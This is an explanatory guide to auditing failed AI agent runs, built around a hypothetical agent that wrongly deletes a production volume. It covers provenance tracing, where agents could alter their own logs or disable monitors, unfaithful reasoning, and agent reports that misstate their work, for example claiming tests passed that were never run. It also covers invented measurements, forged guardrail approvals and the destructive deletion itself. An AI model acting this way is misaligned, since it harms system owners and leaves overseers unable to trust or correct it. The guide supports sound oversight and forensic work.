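AgentSight follows only the agent's process and its descendants, so it would have missed `cleanup.sh` if disk-helper had scheduled the script to run at night. The system's scheduler would have started the script, hours after the agent had exited. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) was built for this case. It labels each model interaction and stores the label in the kernel. When a labelled process writes a file, the file gets the label, and so does any process that later opens or runs the file. The scheduled script would therefore still carry the label of the model interaction that created it.

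One widely read file could pass its label to many unrelated processes. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label at each independent prompt and recording a link to the old one. Bao and colleagues traced two delayed actions back to their origin, but they haven't measured how often labels reach the wrong processes.

They also measured AgentSight's overhead again, with similar tasks on a different machine:

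| Added running time | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, second test | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| compiling software | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

The overhead in the original test averaged 2.9% over the three tasks. The differences between the two AgentSight columns mean little, because each task had only three to five runs and model response times vary. A few percent is small for an agent that spends much of its time waiting for a model.

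### When the right process is missing

Tools without eBPF often check at intervals which processes are running. If a process lives for *L* milliseconds and the tool checks every *T* milliseconds, the chance of seeing it is about *L*/*T*, up to a maximum of 1. Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, measured this by starting short-lived processes at random moments, 30 times for each setting:

| Process lifetime | Time between checks | *L*/*T* | Processes seen |
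|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 82% | 18 of 30 |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 61% | 21 of 30 |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 53% | 13 of 30 |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 3% | 0 of 30 |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 100% | 30 of 30 |

A command that deletes one file may finish in a few milliseconds, so its absence from such a record is weak evidence that it didn't run. The checks also added 62% to 409% to the running time of three workloads that used files and processes heavily. Agent-Warden, which uses eBPF, added 0.2% to 3.5% in its own test of that kind.

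Missed processes also lead to false matches. ExecWeave links a command to a process only if exactly one process fits, which is more careful than choosing the nearest one. But if the tool missed the right process and recorded one similar process, ExecWeave links the command to the wrong one. Wong and Chen confirmed this in a test and therefore mark every link made by this rule as inferred.

### Three places to record, and who can change the record

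| Recording point | What it captures | What it misses | Who can alter the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent framework | prompts, replies, tool calls, any reasoning the provider returns | whatever a command does after it starts | the agent's own process, and often its tools |
| tool or gateway | the exact request and response | actions that take another route | whoever runs the tool or gateway |
| operating system | processes, files and connections on one machine | the purpose of an action, and its effects on other machines | anyone with control of the kernel or the recording program |

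*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) is an example of the first kind. It wraps each of the agent's public methods in code that records when the method starts, finishes or fails. The wrapper also extracts sections that the model has marked as reasoning. Recording at this level is the best way to capture what the model received and wrote, but the agent can often access the record. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that an agent's own tools can edit the transcript files, whereas in an operating system the kernel writes the audit trail.

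For the second kind, Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, put a small program in front of each tool server to log every request and response. They also log shell commands and file changes. The agent can read these logs but can't write to them. Their shell logger works inside bash, so a Python script that starts other programs directly would probably appear as a single command.

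Operating system records are the hardest for an agent to change if it runs with ordinary permissions. Cui and colleagues assume that the kernel and the program that loads their monitor are trustworthy. An agent with administrator rights could switch the monitor off, so a team that gives its agent those rights should keep the evidence on another machine.

Append-only storage protects a record after it has been written by letting programs add entries but not change or delete earlier ones. The storage system has to enforce this restriction, because other programs can still edit an ordinary log file even if the program that writes it only adds entries. A team can also make changes detectable by storing with each entry a hash of that entry and the previous hash, so that a change to entry 9 alters every later hash. However, someone who can rewrite the whole file can recompute all the hashes. Wong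 and Chen give the same warning about any list of hashes stored beside the evidence. The team should therefore copy the latest hash to a separate account every few minutes, though none of these measures helps if the original entry was false.

### Google's separate control plane

Google records an agent's reasons and its actions in separate systems. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) requires agents that work on production systems to log the signals they used, the hypotheses they considered, their reasons for choosing an action, and their confidence. Each agent also has its own identity, separate from any person's, with an unchangeable record of its activity.

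The agents send proposed actions to a control plane called Actus instead of carrying out changes themselves. Actus turns each proposal into an exact plan and tries it in a dry run. It also checks that the action belongs to an open incident and doesn't conflict with other work. If the risk looks high, it requests an engineer's approval. Actus then tracks the operation until it succeeds or fails.

Under these rules, `cleanup.sh` would have had no standing permission to delete volumes. The control plane would have recorded the request to delete data-02, the result of the dry run and the outcome, regardless of what disk-helper had written about its intentions. This record is better evidence than a kernel event because it shows the operation as well as the machine the agent contacted. But it is complete only if agents have no way to reach production except through Actus.

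The logged reasons are harder to check. Google uses a language model to grade its agents' reasoning against examples from human experts. That tests whether the reasoning is good, but an agent can log a good reason that had no effect on its choice.

### Reasoning written before an action

Researchers have often tested stated reasoning by putting a hint in a prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that models frequently follow the hint without mentioning it. It also cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. Disk-helper's model probably didn't need written reasoning to match a name in a note to a name in a list.

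An experiment by Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, comes closer to an agent's situation. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with information about the user's views. They presented this information as either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and put identical text in either the user's message or the result of a tool call.

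One automated judge read only the answer and decided whether it followed the user's preference. Another read only the reasoning and decided whether the model had stated that it would adapt its answer. The researchers counted only cases in which the model took no firm position without the information. If *f* is the share of answers that followed the preference, and *v* is the share of those answers whose reasoning recorded the decision, the unrecorded influence is

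*u* = *f*(1 − *v*)

For example, if half the answers followed the preference and 40% of those recorded the decision, *u* would be 0.5 × 0.6, or 30% of all cases.

Across the four conditions, 43% to 58% of answers followed the preference. On every model, *u* was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the information came from a tool. Telling the models to name their sources and explain how each one shaped the answer narrowed this gap on seven models and widened it on four. A rule like Google's, which requires agents to log the signals they used, may therefore produce an incomplete list.

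The outdated note about data-02 also reached the model as raw text from a tool. The percentages may not apply to the note, since a model might mention relying on a fact more often than it mentions adapting to someone's politics. But the experiment does suggest that the note may have influenced the model even if the reasoning at turn 9 doesn't mention it. If the reasoning does mention it, the investigator has a good lead to test.

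The stored reasoning may also be only a summary, because some providers don't return the full text. The team should label it as a summary or as the full text.

### Explanations written afterwards

Reasoning written before a tool call can affect the call, because the model generates the call from text that includes that reasoning, but an explanation written afterward can't. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied the final reports that coding agents wrote in 5,851 real sessions with 355,942 tool calls. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. Some omission is unavoidable, because the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims.

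When an agent had followed its plan, its report tended to match the sequence of actions in the log. More troublingly, the further the agent had departed from its plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead. One report stated that all tests had passed, although the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. Disk-helper's summary at turn 11 could have the same fault if it listed the clean-up the agent had planned rather than the clean-up it performed.

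Those reports were a routine part of each task. The study didn't test asking an agent about an incident afterwards, which is different because the question starts a new model call. The model answers from the stored conversation, which now includes the outcome and the question's wording but may no longer include the original reasoning. An engineer in an interview may remember something that no log contains, but the model's answer is better treated as a hypothesis based on the same transcript the investigator has.

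### Reconciling records that disagree

Vispute and Kadam automate part of the comparison. After each run, a program checks whether every tool call in the agent's own account also appears in the independent logs, and vice versa, then compares the tool names and inputs. In their example, an agent reported a search in the Montreal region, but its request had gone to Ashburn. The program gives each run a score from 0 to 1. Vispute and Kadam have not yet published a full evaluation. A single score can also hide a serious mismatch. If ten of disk-helper's eleven tool calls matched, the score could still be high even though the eleventh had deleted data-02.

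An investigator can work through a disagreement in this order:

1. Keep the original records separate. Note which program wrote each one and who could have changed it.
2. Join entries by exact identifiers first. The framework can help by writing the number and start time of each process it launches on the `execute_tool` span. Use times and similar text only where no identifier exists, and mark those links as inferred.
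3. For each important action, compare the request, the process that ran and the resulting change. Do this by hand or with exact rules. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model check 99 claims against session logs, it accepted 66, but a person found support for only 36.
4. If an entry is missing, find out whether that recorder could have captured it. The process may have been too short, or the work may have happened on another machine.
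5. If two entries conflict, prefer the one made closest to the event by a program the agent couldn't control. That means the stored input for what the model received, the kernel for what ran, and the storage system for what happened to the volume.
6. Give the whole explanation the strength of its weakest link, as Wong and Chen do, and leave open any link that the evidence doesn't settle.

For the script at turn 9, the records might look like this:

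| Record | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| agent's summary | 14:03:10 | removed old build files |
| `execute_tool` span | 14:02:26 to 14:02:32 | `bash cleanup.sh`, success |
| kernel events | 14:02:30 | `curl`, started by `cleanup.sh`, connected to the storage system |
| storage system's log | 14:02:31 | deleted data-02 with disk-helper's credentials |

The summary is incomplete, and the span is accurate but too coarse. The storage log shows the deletion, and the kernel events show that the script contacted the storage system a second earlier. The team still has to infer that the two entries are linked, because another program could have used the same credentials at that moment. If both records included the connection's network address and port number, the team could usually match them exactly.

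## Finding the step where a run went wrong

Once their records agree, the investigators of the disk-space run know that disk-helper deleted data-02 at turn 9. They still have to find where the run went wrong, and no span marks the step because every tool call returned success. This is common. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, 75.17% of failures were silent, meaning the system returned a plausible but unusable answer without raising an error.

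### Working back from the harm

An investigator who reads a long trace from the top will find many small faults and have no way to tell which of them mattered. It is quicker to start from the harm:

1. Establish the harm from evidence outside the agent's own account. Here, production lost data-02. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the evaluator and the execution environment before blaming an agent, because a faulty test can look like a faulty agent.
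2. Find the action that produced the harm. The storage system's log and the trace both lead to `delete_volume` at turn 9.
3. Go back to the first departure from a sound course. For each earlier step, compare what the model had in its input with what it chose to do.
4. List the later chances to recover, meaning every point at which the agent, a check or a person could still have prevented or undone the harm.

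The third step requires a standard for what counts as an error. The annotators in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) treated a failed search as normal exploration. If the agent repeated the query and got the same useless result, they marked every repeat as contributing to the failure. This judges each step by what the agent could have known at the time, which seems right. By that standard, reading the note at turn 3 wasn't an error, even though the note was out of date.

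The fourth step matters because agents can often still correct an early mistake. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed runs in which several agents discussed a problem over multiple rounds. Missed corrections and bad group decisions were more common than isolated mistakes in the first round. A single agent like disk-helper has no other agents to correct it, so the finding may only partly apply to it.

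### Three different spans

Suppose the team kept the payloads of the disk-space run, and they show the following:

- The instructions said to compress old logs, but at turn 5 the model deleted them.
- The list of volumes from turn 7 gave the time of the last write to data-02, which was that morning.
- At turn 8 the model wrote that data-02 was unused and that it would delete it next.
- At turn 10 the free space had grown only by the size of the old build files, so data-02 had never taken up room on the test server.

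| | Span | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First error | `chat`, turn 5 | the model chose to delete logs it should have compressed |
| Decisive error | `chat`, turn 8 | the model treated data-02 as unused despite that morning's write |
| Harmful action | `execute_tool delete_volume`, turn 9 | the tool deleted data-02 |

Correcting the first error would have saved some logs, but data-02 would still be gone. The model had a chance to recover at turn 9, when it could have checked the volume before requesting the deletion. It had another at turn 10, if the storage system keeps deleted volumes for a while.

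The usual definition of a decisive error comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if run *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let *τ*⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with the mistake at step *t* corrected. The mistake is decisive if *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0. When several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts:

*t*\* = min { *t* : *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

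In the disk-space run, turns 8 and 9 both qualify because a better choice at either would have saved the volume, and the rule selects turn 8.

The definition is unclear about how the steps after *t* change in the corrected run, saying only that they are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If that meant repairing every later mistake, correcting turn 5 would also save data-02, and the first error would always be the decisive one. The definition is useful only if later steps change exactly as much as the correction would make them change, and nobody can be sure how much that is without running the agent again.

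Other researchers define the step differently. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) defines it as the earliest step that introduces the error responsible for the failure. Huo and colleagues look for the point when the failure became inevitable. In this run, that was when `delete_volume` ran, or later if someone could have restored the volume.

The outdated note doesn't fit any of these definitions, because it wasn't a mistake by the agent. An investigator should therefore record the note as a contributing cause alongside the three spans, and wait until the postmortem to examine why nobody updated it.

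### Naming the agent and naming the step

Zhang and colleagues' Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The tasks were real-world questions from two existing test sets, GAIA and AssistantBench. An algorithm assembled the agents for 126 of the runs, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 have up to 130 steps each and came from Magentic-One, a system that engineers designed by hand.

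Three experts spent a total of 84 hours on the labels. For each failure, they named one responsible agent and one step, and explained their choice. They marked between 15% and 30% of their own labels as uncertain, discussed those until they agreed, and then checked one another's work. Their written guideline was to choose the agent that had made the most serious mistake, and then a step by that agent, which doesn't quite match the formal definition. If one agent makes a decisive mistake early and another makes a worse one later, the first agent is responsible under the definition, but annotators following the guideline would choose the second.

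The researchers then used GPT-4o to find the agent and the step in three ways. In the first, it read the whole log at once. In the second, it read the log step by step and stopped at the first mistake it found. In the third, it repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. The table shows the percentage of agents and steps that each method identified correctly when GPT-4o wasn't given the answer to the original question.

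| Method | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| whole log | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| halving | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

On the short runs, no method identified the faulty step more often than random guessing. The paper's headline figures come from two different methods. Reading the whole log identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time on average, and reading step by step identified the faulty step 14.2% of the time on average.

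Part of the gap exists because a run has more steps than agents. The methods also have different weaknesses. A model that reads the whole log can compare the agents but has trouble finding one entry in a long text. A model that stops at the first mistake doesn't read the later steps, so in the disk-space run it would probably stop at turn 5.

Zhang and colleagues also tried using the whole log to identify the agent at fault and then examining only that agent's steps. This method found the right step in 12.3% of the Magentic-One runs but used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the whole log once. When given the whole log, GPT-4o came within five steps of the labelled step 43% of the time.

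Giving the step-by-step method the correct answer raised its accuracy on short runs from 15.3% to 25.5%, which supports starting an investigation from the harm. But on Magentic-One, its accuracy fell slightly, from 8.8% to 7.0%.

These results are for GPT-4o. The reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1 were not consistently better. Much stronger models have since overtaken all three, so the percentages show how hard the task was in early 2025. Across all the Magentic-One failures, the agent that each method named most often was also the one that human annotators named most often, although the methods were often wrong about individual runs. This finding may hold for longer than the percentages, and a team with hundreds of failures could use such a method to decide which agent to fix first.

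### TRAIL's labelled traces

Who&When contains plain conversation logs. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenTelemetry traces, which are closer to what an investigator of a production system would have. It has 148 traces with 1,987 spans, and people found 841 errors in 575 of those spans.

Most of the traces come from a research system that used a manager and a search agent to answer questions from GAIA. The rest come from a single coding agent that tried to fix bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues. The researchers gave the coding agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length, to provoke more errors.

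Four annotators with experience in software engineering and log debugging went through the model and tool spans in order. For each error, they recorded the span, a category, the evidence, a description and the impact (low, medium or high). The categories cover reasoning, system execution, and planning and coordination. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions made up 42% of the errors. Labelling a trace took 30 to 40 minutes, and four rounds of checking added about 80 minutes.

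The reviewers changed about 5% of the spans they checked in a sample of 63 traces. Deshpande and colleagues take this as a sign of high agreement, but it is weaker evidence than having two people label the same trace separately, because a reviewer who sees an existing label may accept it.

TRAIL asks for every error in a trace, whether or not it caused a failure. In the disk-space run, a complete answer would include turns 5 and 8 but wouldn't have to say which one caused the loss of production data. If an error recurs, the model under test should mark the first occurrence, except for excessive tool use, where it should mark the last.

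TRAIL has three main scores. The category score is an F1 score, which combines the share of reported errors that are right with the share of labelled errors found. Location accuracy is the share of reported spans that match a labelled span, and joint accuracy requires both the span and the category to match. Missed errors don't lower location accuracy, so a model that correctly locates one of a trace's four labelled errors and reports nothing else scores 100%.

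The best model in the original test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a joint accuracy of 18.3% on the GAIA traces and 5.0% on the SWE-bench traces. Three of the eight models couldn't process the SWE-bench traces because these averaged more than 600,000 tokens. Scores generally fell as traces got longer. More reasoning raised the location accuracy of OpenAI's o3 on GAIA from 33.1% at the lowest setting to 53.5% at the highest. All eight models were released in 2025 or earlier and are now out of date.

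### Judging one span at a time

*AgentCompass* (Kartik, Sapra and colleagues, 2025) later improved the scores by having a model first plan which spans to examine and then analyse them, with a memory of findings from earlier traces. This helped on GAIA but hardly at all on the longer SWE-bench traces.

*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.4 to judge each model call and tool call separately. The judge scores model calls on how well the output follows the instructions and whether the reasoning is sound, and tool calls on whether they achieved their purpose. A second set of judgements covers the whole run, including whether the agent repeated calls needlessly or left part of the task undone. Another model then translates the results into TRAIL's categories.

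The table gives location accuracy and joint accuracy in percent.

| Judge | GAIA, location | GAIA, joint | SWE-bench, location | SWE-bench, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace | 54.6 | 18.3 | 23.8 | 5.0 |
| AgentCompass | 65.7 | 23.9 | 25.0 | 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole trace | 33.6 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace | 29.2 | 14.6 | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4, separate spans | 82.3 | 61.6 | 86.0 | 63.8 |

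The last row has the best TRAIL scores found as of December 2026. The same model did far worse when it had to read the whole trace, even though Madvil and colleagues left out the traces that didn't fit (6% of the GAIA traces and 23% of the SWE-bench ones).

Shorter inputs are probably not the only reason. By TRAIL's counts, 19% of the SWE-bench spans contain an error, so a judge that picked spans at random would be right about one time in five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never picked a right one, although it named the error categories reasonably well. Perhaps some models recognized errors but gave the wrong span identifiers. A judge that reads one span at a time can't make that mistake, because the software keeps track of which span the judge is reading.

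Madvil and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the method, not the model. Their results show that the method matters a great deal, but they ran their framework only with GPT-5.4, so it is unclear how much a weaker or stronger model would change the scores. Both they and the AgentCompass team work for companies that make evaluation tools, which is another reason to want an independent test.

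One GAIA trace shows why the framework also judges whole runs. The agent had to find two measurements in a video and eventually made them up. Judging single spans revealed the invented figures and a badly formatted tool call, but only judging the whole run revealed the irrelevant searches and the repeated failures to adapt.

Madvil and colleagues also found problems in TRAIL's labels. In one trace, an agent kept calling a tool with malformed arguments. The annotators attributed the error to the tool span in two steps and to the model span in the next two. In another trace, they labelled two searches as needless repetition, although the agent had sensibly simplified its query after the first search failed. Three traces have a perfect overall score despite containing labelled errors. These problems make an accuracy of 86% hard to interpret, because even a judge that was always right would disagree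 with some labels.

### How MAST built its categories

Naming the kind of failure helps a team count similar incidents and choose a repair. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) derives its categories from traces instead of starting with a list. Expert annotators read 150 traces, noted what had gone wrong and grouped similar problems, a method social scientists call grounded theory. They then labelled traces independently, compared the results and rewrote unclear definitions. The resulting Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, coordination between agents, and the checking of results.

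They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance. If annotators agree on a share *p* of cases and would agree on a share *c* by chance, then

*κ* = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

Kappa adjusts agreement for chance, so 90% agreement with 50% expected by chance gives a kappa of 0.8. The MAST annotators reached 0.88 after three rounds, and agreement was 0.79 on systems that had not been used to build the categories. A language model that applied the definitions reached 0.77 against the human labels, but that model is now out of date.

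High agreement shows that people can apply the categories consistently, but not that the categories cover every failure. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) maps MAST onto a list of 65 failure types and finds that 63% of failures reported on GitHub fall into types with no counterpart in MAST, although MAST makes finer distinctions than the list about coordination between agents. In the disk-space run, MAST's modes for missing or incomplete checks would fit turn 8, but they wouldn't identify the outdated note as the cause. MAST also labels a trace as a whole, so an investigator still has to find the step where the run went wrong.

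### Finding faults from telemetry

Sometimes the environment causes the failure. *When Agentic Executions Fail*, from August 2026, tests whether models can recognize such faults from a trace. The researchers ran five applications, including a database assistant and a recruitment assistant, and injected ten types of fault. They delayed replies, corrupted tool results, sent work to the wrong agent and overrode guardrails (checks that should block forbidden requests). This produced 250 faulty traces, each with the same input as one of 25 normal traces.

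Five models each received every trace in a compact form, with one line per span and all signs of the injection removed. The strongest, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right type of fault in 24.8% of the faulty traces, compared with 9% for random guessing. It found the right component in 31% of the traces that had one to find, and got both right in 22%. More capable models exist now and could probably score higher.

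The results varied greatly by fault. For each fault, the table shows how many of 25 traces had the correct type among DeepSeek-v4-pro's first three choices.

| Fault | Found |
|---|---|
| tool returned an error | 24 |
| another agent timed out | 23 |
| slow tool | 11 |
| work sent to the wrong agent | 10 |
| slow reply from another agent | 7 |
| corrupted tool result | 4 |
| call sent to the wrong tool | 3 |
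| repeated identical calls | 2 |
| bypassed guardrail | 1 |
| oversized response in the model's input | 0 |

Explicit errors were easy to find. The model missed most of the loops, even though the compact trace listed how often each call was repeated. A bypassed guardrail was nearly impossible to find, because a forged approval looks exactly like a real one.

Comparing against a normal run of the same task made some faults easier to detect. For Qwen3-14B, one of the smaller models, it raised detection of oversized responses by 55 percentage points and of slow tools by 35. It didn't help with bypassed guardrails, and it made corrupted results harder to recognize. In the disk-space run, comparison with an earlier clean-up might draw attention to the extra `delete_volume` call, but someone would still have to know that deleting data-02 was wrong.

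In a repeat of the DeepSeek-v4-pro test, overall accuracy stayed within a point, but 48% of the model's first choices changed. A single answer about an incident is therefore weak evidence, so an investigator should ask the model several times and see which answers recur.

### Injected and natural failures

Injected faults are very useful for testing because the researchers know where they put them. *VERSE* (2026) uses 1,354 runs with one injected fault each. Its diagnostic model listed the correct class of fault in 98.7% of runs, but it listed 2.9 classes on average, and its first choice was correct in 62.0% of runs. It named the exact step in only 36.9% of runs and came within one step in 57.3%. As in Who&When, finding the step was the hardest part, and here the reason can't be that people disagree about where the fault is.

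The disadvantage of injecting errors is that they may be easier to recognize than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with a simple classifier that only weighs the words in each turn. On natural failures, GPT-4.1 was right 54.5% of the time and the word classifier 20.0%. The word classifier did better on injected failures, and because these made up 66.3% of the test set, the two methods tied overall. The top-ranked method kept its lead only when injected failures made up more than 63.0% of the test set.

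All the coding failures in that test were injected and most of the other agent failures were natural, so some of the difference may come from the type of task. But in a separate set of 468 agent failures, a turn's words were a better guide to the error than its structure only when the error was injected. This suggests that injected errors do have telltale wording.

Injected faults and natural failures are best scored separately. Injected faults are good for testing whether a tool can find a known problem, such as a timeout, and whether it raises false alarms on normal runs. Natural failures are a better guide to cases like the disk-space run, where an old note, a careless reading and a powerful tool together caused the loss.

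### When people disagree about the step

For natural failures, the correct answer is a human judgement about which step went wrong, and people agree less on it as runs get longer. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators labelled 486 failed runs. Their agreement on the critical step, measured by kappa, was 0.91 for runs that averaged 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs that averaged 120.

In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators independently chose the earliest point at which someone could usefully intervene. All three chose the same point in 73.88% of cases, and at least two did in 95.90%. On average, any two annotators agreed about 81% of the time (73.88% plus a third of the 22.02% where exactly two agreed). A tool that matched one annotator 81% of the time would therefore do about as well as a second annotator, and a higher score might only mean that it had learned the first annotator's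 habits.

Disagreement among labellers also limits what a perfect tool could score. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a tool that is always right scores 90%, and one that scores 95% must be reproducing some of the labellers' mistakes. Small differences in score are therefore weak evidence that one tool is better than another.

*RecordRoute* (2026) allows several acceptable agents and steps for the same failure, which is fairer when more than one answer is defensible. In the disk-space run, one expert might reasonably choose turn 8, where the model misread the evidence, and another might reasonably choose turn 9, the last chance to check. A team that labels its own failures should have two people label a sample separately and publish their agreement beside any tool's score. In a real incident, the investigator can keep both turns as candidates and test each by rerunning the agent with that step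 changed.

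## Testing a suspected cause by running the agent again

The investigators of the disk-space run now have three suspected causes: the outdated note from turn 3, the misreading at turn 8 and the unchecked deletion at turn 9. To find out whether data-02 would have survived without one of them, the investigators have to change that one and run the agent again.

### Playback and re-runs

In a playback, software steps through the recorded run and takes every model reply and tool result from the record, so it calls no model and produces the same result each time. Playback is useful for checking the ordinary code around the model, for instance whether the program put the note into the input at turn 9. It can't show what the model would have written after reading a different note, because the record holds no reply to that input.

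The model generates new responses in a re-run, so the result is one sample of what could happen. A re-run in which disk-helper doesn't delete the data-02 volume doesn't contradict the record, and repeating the deletion wouldn't explain why it happened. To learn anything from re-runs, investigators need to measure how often the deletion occurs over many of them, under conditions that match those of the original run.

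*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists the places where two runs of an agent can diverge. The table shows what to save, based on that list.

| What a re-run needs | In the disk-space run | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| model version | the response name on the `chat` spans | the re-run tests a different model |
| settings | temperature, output limit, reasoning level | the rates may shift |
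| full input | instructions, request and history up to turn 3 | the model answers a different question |
| tool definitions | the names and descriptions of `delete_volume` and the other tools | the model may choose other tools |
| tool results | the note, the list of volumes | the model sees different evidence |
| state of the outside world | files, volumes, last write times, the clock | new tool calls return today's answers |
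| the agent's own program | parser, retries, time limits | the same reply may lead to a different action |

A team has to save most of this before anything goes wrong. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) treat each possible cause of an incident as a hypothesis and ask which records would test it. They want developers and deployers to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools, and to give investigators access to the system itself.

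### Why the same input gives different outputs

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and other software uses the scores to choose one. At a temperature above zero, the software picks a token at random, favouring those with higher scores. At temperature zero it always picks the highest-scoring token, which should make the output repeatable, but the same input often produces different outputs on a provider's servers.

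The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the first sum is rounded, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds. The scores for disk-helper's request may therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their ranking, and the model continues from a different text.

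*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) demonstrates the effect. Researchers sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, these routines increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving software has begun to adopt such routines.

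Hardware and batch size can also change a model's results. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. Both figures fell to zero when the researchers used 32-bit numbers instead of a common 16-bit format.

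Caching is another source of variation for agents, because they resend their history at every turn and servers usually cache it. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this on 80 multi-turn tool-use tasks, with small open models at temperature zero and one request at a time. With caching off, every repeat matched exactly. Turning caching on changed the course of 36% to 91% of the tasks, depending on the model and its number format. The researchers could reproduce each cached run by restoring the cache, but an agent's trace wouldn't normally include the cache's state because it isn't part of the request.

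Fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee an identical rerun either. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) resent identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company, and none of four comparisons matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. The hosted sample is tiny, but a team that uses a hosted model should plan to compare rates across repeated runs rather than expect an exact repeat.

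Setting the temperature to zero to make the re-runs more consistent would also be a mistake. If disk-helper originally ran at a temperature of 1, re-runs at zero would mostly follow the model's most likely path and could miss the one that led to the deletion.

### Restoring a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved state from which the agent can resume. To test the note's effect, the team should resume just after `read_file` at turn 3, before the model has seen the result. Editing the note only in the input for turn 9 would miss the note's indirect effect through what the model wrote at turn 8.

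A checkpoint can be incomplete even when every copy restored from it behaves the same way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools fail at random, and restored each one five times. The restored copies had matching hashes and then behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The checkpoint had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving that position removed every difference. A fixed script chose the actions in this test, and the final grades never changed, so the size of the effect on a real agent is unknown. The test does show that at least one restored copy has to be compared with the original run, not only with other copies.

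### The procedure

1. **Fix the outcome in advance.** Here it is whether the agent requests the deletion of data-02 at any point before it finishes. A simple program can decide this, which is more reliable than asking another model to judge.

2. **Restore the checkpoint in isolation.** Use a copy of the test server, with no production credentials.

3. **Decide where each tool result comes from.** If the agent repeats a recorded call in the same state, return the recorded result. Otherwise run the call on the copy or simulate it. Recorded results run out quickly: when Pakhomov and Nijkamp let a model continue live, 52 of 56 calls had already left the original path. `delete_volume` should only log the request and return its usual success message.

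4. **Re-run without any change.** If disk-helper never deletes the volume in 20 unchanged re-runs, the checkpoint may be missing something, or the original run may have been unlucky. An outcome with a true rate of 5% fails to appear in 20 runs 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

5. **Change one thing.** Replace the sentence about data-02 and keep the rest of the note, including roughly its length. The corrected note should also reach the model in the same way, as the result of `read_file`. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which moving an identical false claim from the model's own reasoning to a user, tool or memory message raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points.

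6. **Run both versions many times.** Alternate between them, so that any change in the provider's service affects both, and compare the rates.

### Twenty runs with each note

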